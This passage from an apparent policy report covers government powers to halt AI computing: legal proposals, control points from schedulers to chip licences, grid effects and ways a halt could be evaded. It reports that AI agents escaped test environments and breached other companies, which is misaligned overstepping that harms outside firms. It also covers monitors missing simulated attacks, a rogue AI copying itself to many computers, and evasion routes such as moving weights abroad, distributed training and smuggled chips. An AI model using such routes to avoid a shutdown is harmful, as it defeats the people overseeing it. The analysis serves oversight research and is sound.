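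Clause 43 would be easier to use in secret than new clause 12. Ministers could withhold their reasons from the organisation concerned on national-security grounds. They would normally lay each direction before Parliament, but could decline on the same grounds. Ben Spencer, the opposition spokesman, asked how anyone would then know a direction existed. A ministerial letter of 19 February confirmed the exception, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

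The holder of the power may have changed since then. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that by late August the government had proposed deleting a reference to the Secretary of State from the bill's provisions on directions.

### What the European Union and China can order

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Commission's power to fine these providers was due to start on 2 August 2026. Providers that do not comply can be fined up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum American penalty.

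The Act is a poor basis for an emergency stop. The Commission may first evaluate the model and hold a structured dialogue with the company. Withdrawal applies only to the EU market, so a developer could keep training the model and running it for users elsewhere. A national regulator can sometimes act faster under another law, as Italy's data-protection authority did with ChatGPT in 2023.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators order a company to suspend a service if a violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not models still in development. Separately, the Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area during a major public-security incident, if the State Council approves. Chinese officials can probably get companies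 to do more than the written law provides for. During university entrance exams, for example, several companies disabled the same chatbot features without any published order.

### How the proposals compare with shutdown law

India's shutdown rules are a useful comparison because they are unusually detailed.

| | India's shutdown rules | AI Kill Switch Act | New clause 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Public order, state security and similar grounds | A defined incident has occurred | An AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk |
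| Decision-maker | Union Home Secretary, or the head of a state's home department | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State |
| Time limit | 15 days for each order, renewable | None | None |
| Review | Three civil servants, within five days | The same Secretary, then a federal appeals court | High Court, once officials use enforcement powers |
| Publication | The government must publish the order | Report to Congress, with no deadline or duty to publish | Report to Parliament within seven days |

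Both AI proposals have a more specific trigger than India's rules and provide for court review, but they are weaker on time limits. The American bill is also weaker on publication, and it exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information requests.

Because these powers have no time limit, they could be used for a pause as well as an emergency stop. An order under the American bill could last for years if the courts accepted that it was still proportionate to the original incident. New clause 12 would have kept a data centre closed until its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

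### Would officials abuse the power?

Governments have often used shutdown powers against protesters and political opponents, and officials might misuse a similar power over AI. They could shut down a popular chatbot before an election or punish a developer that had offended the government. Some observers suspected this motive in June 2026, but the administration denied it.

The American bill defines an incident loosely, which makes selective enforcement easier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that AI agents escaped test environments and breached other companies, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. If each case counted as a covered incident, the Secretary could choose which of the three companies to shut down.

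In October the British government proposed a clause to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, leaving the details to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that ministers would get very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

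Someone other than the government might also use the switch. In the debate of 16 June, several MPs warned that a hostile state could remotely disable Chinese-made buses and industrial equipment. A shutdown mechanism in every large data centre would also be a tempting target, although a secure line to the minister would reduce the risk. The American government is itself a possible threat to other countries. In a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that sells privacy software, 74% of respondents were worried about losing access to services. Proton benefits from such worries, but the June order did cut off foreign users of Fable 5 without warning.

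Governments may abuse a power to stop AI compute less than they abuse internet shutdowns. Switching off one company's model does not stop protesters from contacting one another, so a government facing unrest would gain much less from it than from cutting the network. A large developer can also afford better lawyers than most people who lose their internet access.

Supporters of a specific law can also point out that officials already have a version of this power with fewer safeguards, as the June order showed. A specific law would give judges definite requirements to check, and such requirements helped people challenge the exam shutdown in West Bengal. How much protection the law gave would depend on its details.

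The American bill would give officials fewer pretexts if every incident had to involve serious harm. But officials would then have to wait for the harm, which is a bad rule if the first incident could be catastrophic. New clause 12 was better on this point, because it required an actual compromise but only a risk of catastrophe.

Automatic expiry would force officials to justify keeping a system off, but it does little if the same officials can keep renewing the order, as happened with the internet shutdown in Manipur. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is stricter because it also requires Parliament's approval. Sobel cited that Act as a precedent for his clause but did not copy its time limit. An AI law could go further and require a court or legislature to approve every renewal.

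Independent review would help most in a long pause, when the courts have time to act. No court ruled on the June order before it ended. Under the American bill, the first appeal would go to the official who issued the order, and the appeals court would have no deadline to rule. Congress could instead require a judge to confirm each order within a few days. The judge could examine secret evidence, and the order would stay in force during the review, so the government would not have to delay an urgent stop.

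## At which points could AI compute be stopped?

A government could try to stop AI computing by acting on a model service, a cloud account, the software that assigns jobs to chips, a site's internet link, the power inside a building, the grid supply or the chips themselves. A few companies own most of the chips, so orders to those companies could stop much of the computing. But the chips are spread over many sites, and a data centre can keep computing after it loses its grid connection.

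### How concentrated is AI compute?

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To compare different chips, it converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, though smuggling makes the Chinese share uncertain.

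The largest known site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI, its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts and is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. The five sites with the most power account for 28% of the 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. However, sites are much harder to list than owners. In September 2026, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put their share of global AI compute at only 44%.

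AI developers often use chips owned by other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These figures are rough, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. SpaceX has since started renting chips to Anthropic too. A government that did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to stop could therefore go to a few cloud companies instead.

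Stopping the leading labs would leave many chips running, because most AI compute probably goes to other users, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta, for example, use AI chips to choose which adverts and posts people see.

By Cowie's 2012 count, Egypt, Iran and 70 other countries each had between three and nine international operators. Reaching the owners of 71% of the world's AI compute would take a government about as many phone calls as disconnecting one of those countries. The other 29% would be much harder to reach because it belongs to many more owners, and it is enough for a great deal of training. According to Epoch AI, a lab with the equivalent of one million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time.

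### Seven places to intervene

The table below assumes that whoever receives the order obeys it. The time for the model service comes from a documented case, Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The other times are rough estimates.

| Point of control | Who acts | Time needed | What it stops | What it misses | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Developer | Under five hours from the written order | Outside use of a model | Training and internal use | Yes |
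| Cloud account | Cloud provider | Minutes to hours | One customer's work with that provider | The customer's chips elsewhere | Yes |
| Job scheduler | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes | A chosen training run or model | Copies on other systems | Yes |
| Internet link | Site or network operator | Minutes | Remote use | Work that has its data on site | Yes |
| Building power | Data-centre operator | An hour or more, if orderly | Everything in the building | Other sites | Yes |
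| Grid supply | Electricity supplier | Seconds to minutes | Power from the grid | Chips on backup or on-site power | Yes |
| Chip | Whoever controls its licence | Up to the length of the licence | Chips without a valid licence | Older chips without the feature | No |

### Stopping the software

A job scheduler is a program that assigns chips to tasks. Engineers can use it to cancel one training run without stopping anything else, which makes it the most precise way to carry out a workload stop. But they have to know which job to cancel, and anyone with the right access can restart it from the last saved copy of the weights.

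Cutting off an account is less precise but harder for the customer renting the chips to undo. The provider can revoke the credentials that the customer's programs use and take back the machines. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, already sells a more limited version called Agent Kill Switch, which can block a single request, one AI agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The product denies agents the credentials they need, so it would not end a training run.

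Large services are also built to survive the loss of a data centre. When one site fails, traffic may move to another region, copies of the program may restart there, and queued tasks may still run. An agent may have started actions in other companies' systems that would continue after the model stopped. *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an A-Team Insight article for the financial technology industry, therefore recommends freezing task queues and revoking access as well as stopping the model. It also warns that closing a whole data centre could interrupt trading, payments and other services that share the building. An order that named the model and covered every region would avoid many of these problems, provided the companies knew where the model was running.

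Developers are building faster ways to halt their own AI systems. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced an AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be acting dangerously. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the company would have had ample time to stop the agents.

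Being able to stop AI compute quickly is of little use if nobody notices the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. The results are from the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the monitoring may have improved since.

### What cutting the internet link would do

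Cutting a site's internet link stops outsiders from using its models. It also stops an AI agent running there from reaching computers elsewhere, which could be very useful if the agent is attacking them. But a training run with its data on site can continue, because the chips exchange results over the building's internal network.

Cutting a data center's internet connection would stop some training runs. A developer may spread one run over several sites, which then have to keep exchanging updates, though private cables might carry these. A run may also depend on a scheduler or password-checking system located elsewhere. But a government could not rely on the cut to stop a run, and cutting the connection first might make matters worse, because engineers who would have ended the run remotely would be locked out and have to travel to the site.

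Restricting the links inside the building would make more sense. Chips in a large training run have to share their results constantly, so slowing the connections between them could make the run impractical while leaving small groups of chips able to serve finished models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists such limits among the controls that governments could apply at data centres. The institute is a California non-profit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development.

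### What happened when data centres left the grid

Virginia has had at least three large, accidental tests of what happens when data centres lose their grid supply. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a high-voltage line in the area served by the utility Dominion Energy. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which led to six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage nearby fell to 25–40% of normal, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand.

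NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centres had switched themselves to backup power and that utility equipment had disconnected none of the load. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the continent's power grid. In most backup designs, batteries take over instantly and last long enough for a generator to start. In others, a heavy spinning wheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts. Some data centres also count disturbances, and if they detect three within about a minute, they stay on backup until someone reconnects them by hand. This is the main reason about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid at the third fault and did not return for hours.

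About 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off again on 17 February 2025, according to PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States. On 22 July 2026, after a line failed at 7:56 a.m., data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group to leave the grid. Total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or 3.8%.

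None of these events was a power-down. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, explains that a data centre normally switches to backup power and keeps computing "without dropping a transaction". If an electricity supplier cut off an AI data centre, it would probably keep computing too, at least at first.

How long the chips could keep running would depend mainly on fuel. A large diesel generator burns very roughly 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour, so a campus drawing 700 megawatts would need about 190,000 litres an hour, or around 150 large tanker loads a day. A government could stop those deliveries fairly easily. But some data centres are connected directly to an adjacent power plant, which officials would have to shut down separately. Other sites may not have enough generators for all their chips, in which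 case some of the chips would lose power immediately.

### Why a sudden stop strains the grid

Power stations must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at each moment. When a lot of demand disappears, the generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment or make more customers disconnect, as happened in July 2026. Operators respond by turning down power stations, but some may already be at their minimum output.

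The events of July 2024 and July 2026 both stayed within safe limits. In 2024, grid frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it. In 2026, PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and NERC allows 30.

Halting AI worldwide could involve much more power. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts including cooling, and data centres like these typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity. Turning them all off would therefore remove about 12 to 16 gigawatts of demand, three to four times as much as the July 2026 event. The sites are on several separate grids, which would spread the loss, but a large cluster could still seriously disrupt its grid if every operator obeyed the order in the same minute.

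A staged power-down would avoid most of this risk. Grid operators would need advance notice and an agreed rate for each site to reduce its load, and they would have to coordinate sites that share lines. Data centres would also need to reconnect gradually, because a sudden return of demand can be as disruptive as a sudden loss.

Grid planners are starting to collect the information this would require, though their aim is to prevent blackouts. In May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asked them to find out how quickly each large computing site can raise and lower its demand, what on-site generation it has, and whether the site is used for AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or something else. It also asked grid operators to set up direct communication with the sites. These steps are voluntary,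 but federal regulators have since ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for such sites by 31 December 2026. PJM expects rules on staying connected during minor faults to follow in 2027.

### The Texas disconnection law

Texas already gives its grid operator, ERCOT, considerable control over data centres. Utility Dive reports that under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, large non-critical users on the state's main transmission grid must accept cuts during "firm load shed", when the operator has to disconnect customers to keep the system from failing. The Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* requires utilities to have a procedure for cutting off such customers. Any necessary equipment must be installed before a customer is connected, so older sites may lack it. The law firm Pillsbury says that sites drawing on an existing power plant must have a "kill switch"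 controlled by ERCOT.

The Texas law would not work well as an off switch for AI. When ERCOT has used up nearly all its other options, it can have a utility order a large customer to reduce its load or start its backup generators, according to the text published by the Texas Legislature. A data centre could comply by starting its generators, without turning off any chips. Firm load shed can cut off the grid supply, but the data centre could still run on backup power. Lawmakers also wrote these powers for electricity shortages, and an AI emergency might not qualify.

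Even so, the law solves some of the practical problems. A utility that has installed the equipment and agreed a procedure could act much faster than one that had to work out during an emergency which breaker supplied which building. An AI law could also add a duty to keep the generators off.

### Controls inside the chip

A switch in the chip itself would work whatever was supplying the electricity. There are two main proposals, and they do quite different things.

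A location check would tell the authorities where a chip is. A server in a known place would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server would time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

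If a server gets a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a message, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. In practice it would be much closer, because signals travel more slowly through real networks than light does through empty space. Several servers in different places could narrow down the location. The check would help inspectors find a missing chip, but it would not stop the chip from computing.

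An operating licence could stop AI compute at the chip itself. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with valid authorisation, as Axios reports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a version that works offline. A chip could be licensed for a certain amount of computing and stop once it had used that up, unless the authorities renewed the licence. The paper also suggests caps on how much computing a chip may do, and chips that can work only in fixed groups, to prevent anyone from assembling a large cluster.

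Expiring licences would suit a pause better than an emergency. If licences lasted 30 days, a chip that had just received one could run for another month. Hour-long licences would stop chips quickly, but a fault in the licensing system could then shut down AI services at hospitals and banks. A remote command to cancel licences early would solve the timing problem, but only for chips that could still receive the command.

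### What is ready, and what manufacturers object to

Barnett and colleagues rate each measure's technological readiness as high, medium or low. High means there are no technological obstacles, and low means there is no working prototype and important details remain undefined. The table lists the ratings most relevant to halting compute.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
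| Periodic inspections of data centres | High |
| Monitoring or restricting chips at the data-centre level | High |
| Shutting down chip factories in a way others can verify | High |
| Moving AI compute into a small number of registered data centres | Medium |
| Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Medium |
| Location checks built into chips | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting use through chip hardware | Low |
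| Monitoring or restricting use through software | Low |

These are the institute's preliminary estimates from 2025, and some are debatable. The high rating for data-centre controls covers everything from a simple off switch to working out what the chips are computing from outside measurements, which is surely much harder. The low rating for chip hardware may be too pessimistic, since the Center for a New American Security says versions of the technology already exist but need strengthening against attack. Al Ramiah and colleagues also accept that not all the hardware controls are ready to use, but this is not really independent support, because they took most of their proposals from the institute's earlier work.

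In August 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said that its products had no kill switches and should not have any. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may well avoid chips that another government can disable. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in a chip it sold in China.

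Security is a serious objection to any remote off switch. Someone who gained control of it could stop chips at many sites at once, and backup power would not keep the services running because the chips themselves would be off. The electricity grid would also suddenly lose the chips' demand. An expiring licence is somewhat safer because nobody can use it to stop every chip immediately, though an attacker could still block renewals.

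Most existing chips have no such feature, and it may be impossible to add one securely. Barnett and colleagues also propose a moratorium on making new AI chips, which would not require modifying any chips. Only dozens of factories make advanced chips, and governments could monitor them from outside, for instance by satellite or by tracking their electricity use. A moratorium would limit how much compute was available during a long pause, but it would not affect chips already in use.

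A separate appendix to the institute's paper covers emergencies. It describes shutting down an AI system as fairly straightforward if the system is confined to data centres. If the system has copied itself to many personal computers, finding and stopping all the copies may be impossible. The appendix mentions cutting off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses and using cyberweapons as last resorts that need more research. Cutting the grid seems a particularly poor choice if the system is also in data centres, because they have much better backup power than the homes and hospitals around them.

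### One campus, from the order to a verified stop

Suppose a government orders a data center campus with a total capacity of one gigawatt to power down. A cloud company owns the campus, and one developer rents all of it for a training run and to serve a public model. The campus is drawing 700 megawatts, or 70% of its capacity, which is the middle of Epoch AI's range for average use.

The remaining figures are assumptions. After all the jobs end, idle machines and cooling still use 200 megawatts. The grid operator lets the load fall by 20 megawatts a minute. Both companies obey, the necessary engineers are already on site, and government inspectors set out as soon as the order is issued.

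| Step | Time taken | Time since the order | Load at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner confirms that the order is genuine and contacts the developer and grid operator | 60 minutes | 1 hour | 700 MW |
| The developer warns users and saves the model weights | 15 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes | 700 MW |
| Engineers close the public service and end the training run in stages | 25 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 200 MW |
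| Engineers disable the generators and backup batteries while the cooling runs | 30 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes | 200 MW |
| Engineers turn off the machines and cooling, then open the main breakers | 10 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 0 MW |
| Inspectors, who arrived four hours after the order, check the site | 4 hours | 8 hours | 0 MW |

On these assumptions, the computing stops after an hour and 40 minutes and the power goes off 40 minutes later. The result depends most on the first step. If the owner took 4 hours and 38 minutes to act, as long as Anthropic took to withdraw Fable 5, the power-down would take almost six hours. Ignoring the grid operator's limit would save at most 35 minutes.

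If there were only one campus, the grid could probably cope without that limit, since 700 megawatts is less than half the amount lost in July 2024. The same reasoning would not apply to ten such campuses on the same grid, which would together draw 7,000 megawatts, nearly twice the amount lost in July 2026.

Inspectors could not rely on the electricity meter alone, because in the Virginia events grid demand fell while the computers kept running on backup power. Inspectors would also have to examine the generators, batteries and any on-site power plant, then seal the breakers or leave someone to watch them. If the order had covered only the training run, the engineers could have finished sooner, but the inspection would have been much harder.

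## Could AI computing continue elsewhere?

A government that shut down every AI data centre on its territory might only push the work abroad or into hiding. Cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent, because it is large-scale computing that governments have ordered to stop, and researchers have measured the result. After China's ban in 2021, miners working abroad or in secret replaced nearly all the lost computing within about six months. Training a leading AI model would be much harder to move or hide than mining, but running an existing model takes so few chips that no national order could stop it completely.

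### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to solve a mathematical puzzle by making enormous numbers of guesses, and the winner earns new bitcoin. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate. Researchers can estimate the worldwide hashrate from how quickly miners find solutions, without relying on miners' own reports, but they are much less certain about where the miners are.

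Chinese authorities cracked down on Bitcoin mining in June 2021, and the worldwide hashrate fell by 38% that month. This was roughly China's entire share, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). Declared mining in mainland China fell from about three-quarters of the world total in September 2019 to almost nothing. The crackdown explains only part of that decline, because China's share was already falling sharply beforehand, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021).

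Bitcoin's worldwide hashrate had almost fully recovered by late December 2021 and reached a new record in February 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The United States gained the most, with its share rising from 16.8% in April 2021 to 35.4% in August. Part of that rise came from the drop in China's hashrate, which increased every other country's share, but the American hashrate itself also grew by more than 60% between June and August.

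Some of the mining never left China, or soon restarted there. In the Cambridge data, China has no mining in July and August 2021, then 22% of the world total in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had kept working and used foreign proxy servers to hide their location, then felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. Germany and Ireland together appeared to host 9% of the world's mining in August, although the researchers know of no significant mining in either country. But the 38% fall in June was real, so most Chinese machines must have stopped for at least a few weeks.

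China still bans Bitcoin mining, yet it had about 14% of worldwide mining in late October 2025, the third-largest share, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. China's hashrate was more than three times its January 2022 level. The number of hidden sites may not have tripled, because newer machines make more guesses for the same electricity.

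Miners had a strong reason to carry on. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that the Bitcoin network pays out the same amount however many machines compete, so each remaining miner earns more when others stop. AI has no such fixed payout, but if one country halted its developers, their customers would look for other suppliers and rivals abroad would have a chance to get ahead.

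### Kazakhstan's internet shutdown, January 2022

Kazakhstan took in many of the displaced miners. TechSpot's *Bitcoin's global hashrate tumbles after Kazakhstan shuts off country's internet* gives an estimate of about 88,000 machines moved there from China. The internet went down across Kazakhstan on 5 January 2022, some time after 4:30 p.m. local time (Cloudflare, 2022), during violent protests that began over fuel prices.

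During Kazakhstan's internet shutdown, about 12% of Bitcoin's worldwide computing power, or hashrate, disappeared within a few hours (Tully, 2022, *Kazakhstan internet shutdown sheds light on a big Bitcoin mining mystery*). By the next day, the hashrate of major mining pools, which combine the work of many miners, was down about 14% (BusinessLIVE, 2022, *Kazakhstan crackdown has outsize effect on bitcoin mining*). Kazakhstan had 18% of the world's mining in August 2021 and 13% in January 2022, so most of its miners evidently stopped. By 10 January, the internet was partly back and the pools' loss had narrowed to about 2.2% (CoinDesk, 2022, *Major Mining Pools’ Bitcoin Hashrate Nears Recovery*).

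These figures are rough because miners' luck in finding solutions varies from day to day. One estimate in ForkLog (2022) put the whole network slightly above its 4 January level while the shutdown was still in effect. But ForkLog also quotes Alan Dordzhiev, the head of Kazakhstan's mining industry association, as saying that mining farms had stopped operating for the duration of the shutdown.

The shutdown interrupted mining because miners need an internet connection. Each solution changes the next puzzle, about once every ten minutes, and a machine that has not received the latest solution makes useless guesses. An AI training run with its data on site can continue without a connection.

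The cut also stopped miners whom the government had failed to control. In 2021 Kazakhstan's energy ministry thought unregistered miners might be using up to 1.2 gigawatts, twice as much as registered ones. The computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest known AI site, uses about as much power, but the miners were spread over many places. After the unrest, the state told most miners to stop, and police closed sites whose managers did not cooperate, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023).

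### How AI clusters differ from mining farms

Each cryptocurrency mining machine works independently, so it earns the same whether its owner runs ten in a shed or ten thousand in a warehouse. But training a leading AI model requires a very large number of chips working together. The table gives typical figures.

| | Bitcoin mining | Training a leading model | Running an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
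| Smallest useful size | One machine | Tens of thousands of chips or more | One computer for a small model, one or more servers for a large one |
| Power and heat | About 3 kilowatts per machine, cooled by fans | Tens of megawatts to over a gigawatt, often with liquid cooling | From a few hundred watts to about 10 kilowatts per server |
| Links between machines | None | Very fast and constant | Fast links inside a server, few or none between copies |
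| Outside connection | Essential | Not needed if the data is on site | Needed only for remote users |
| Hardware | Mining chips, useless for AI | Scarce, recent AI chips | Older AI chips, or gaming chips for small models |

Power use makes large clusters hard to hide. Colossus 2's computing equipment draws about 0.83 kilowatts per Nvidia H100 equivalent. At that rate, 1,000 H100s need less than a megawatt, which a large office building might use, while 100,000 need about 83 megawatts, plus power for cooling. A site of that size needs a substantial grid connection or its own power plant, and its cooling equipment is visible from the air.

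### Moving the work abroad

The quickest way for a developer to continue is to copy its model weights to an existing data centre in another country. Moving the chips is much slower, because they need a new building with enough power, which usually takes a year or more to prepare.

How much AI work could move abroad depends on which country orders the halt. If Italy halted all AI compute, developers would barely notice. If the United States did, developers would have to share much less compute, because the country has acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022. The shortage might be temporary, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the other 28% of the world's compute grew at this rate, it would equal the present world total in about 17 months. The American government could slow this growth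 by withholding chips, because American companies design most of them.

Companies already use chips abroad to get around limits at home. Chinese customers can generally rent chips outside China without breaking American export rules. An order for a developer to halt would therefore have to cover work it does through foreign cloud companies. The developer's home government would need those companies or their governments to help enforce the order.

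### Smuggled and undeclared chips

The best evidence on hidden chips comes from smuggling to China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

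Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged were diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts at between 10% and 80%. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the total for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure for that year is close, but its second method is based largely on CNAS's model, so the agreement provides little extra support for either estimate.

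Customs records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in how the two countries classify goods might explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert AI servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that a front company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in 2025. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive auditors. Cameras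 recorded one defendant using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels. He pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

Newer cases suggest the trade has continued. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 advanced servers and described an Nvidia manager as the central figure (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). On 1 October, a Californian company owner was arrested after an FBI investigation, accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). In November, a CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned firms in the United States were leasing or reselling advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle,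 *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*, 2026).

The smuggled chips together roughly match what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. But many buyers ordered only a few hundred at a time, and scattered chips are far more useful for running models than for training a leading one. A government could collect them into a single cluster, but a company hiding from its own government would struggle to do so because the cluster would need hundreds of megawatts in one place. The Chinese buyers did not have to hide from their government, since selling export-controlled chips is legal in China.

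Official policy can also affect China's chip supply more than smuggling does. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit sales of up to a million chips, well above Epoch AI's central estimate of all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025.

### Open-weight models on smaller machines

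No order can recall an open-weight model, because anyone may have downloaded it. Whether people can run it depends mainly on memory:

memory needed in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Engineers often compress a model's parameters, or weights, to four bits each with only a modest loss of quality. A model with 70 billion parameters then takes up about 35 gigabytes, which a powerful desktop computer can hold. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes, which would fit on one server with eight H100 GPUs. Both also need some working memory.

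A halt could stop companies publishing better open-weight models, but it couldn't remove the existing ones. A cloud ban would still reduce how many copies people could run and how fast. That would help if the danger came from thousands of AI agents working at once, but would hardly help if one copy could cause the harm. Users can also modify a published model with far less computing than its training took, so its abilities may change.

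### Training spread over many sites

A developer might try to avoid attention by dividing a training run between many small sites, but the sites would have to keep exchanging updates to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full update is two terabytes. Sending it takes about four and a half hours over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection, or less than three minutes at 100 gigabits per second.

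If chips share results after every step, as they do inside a single data centre, even three minutes is far too long. Engineers can instead let each site work alone for hundreds of steps before it shares a compressed update. This makes training over long distances possible, though less efficient and much more complicated to engineer. A hidden run would still need tens of thousands of scarce chips.

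Spreading the run across small sites can help a developer hide it from inspectors, but it also makes the run depend on internet connections, as Bitcoin mining does. An internet shutdown could therefore stop or badly slow the run, and steady transfers of this size between sites might help investigators find it.

### What if the model has already spread?

An AI system would be hardest to stop if it had copied itself to computers around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three drastic responses that the United States might try on its own at short notice: a worldwide internet shutdown, nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics on the ground, and other AI systems built to fight the first one. He found none of them reliable. Nuclear explosions, for example, could cause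 enormous damage to power grids and provoke nuclear retaliation, while buildings might shield much of the computing equipment.

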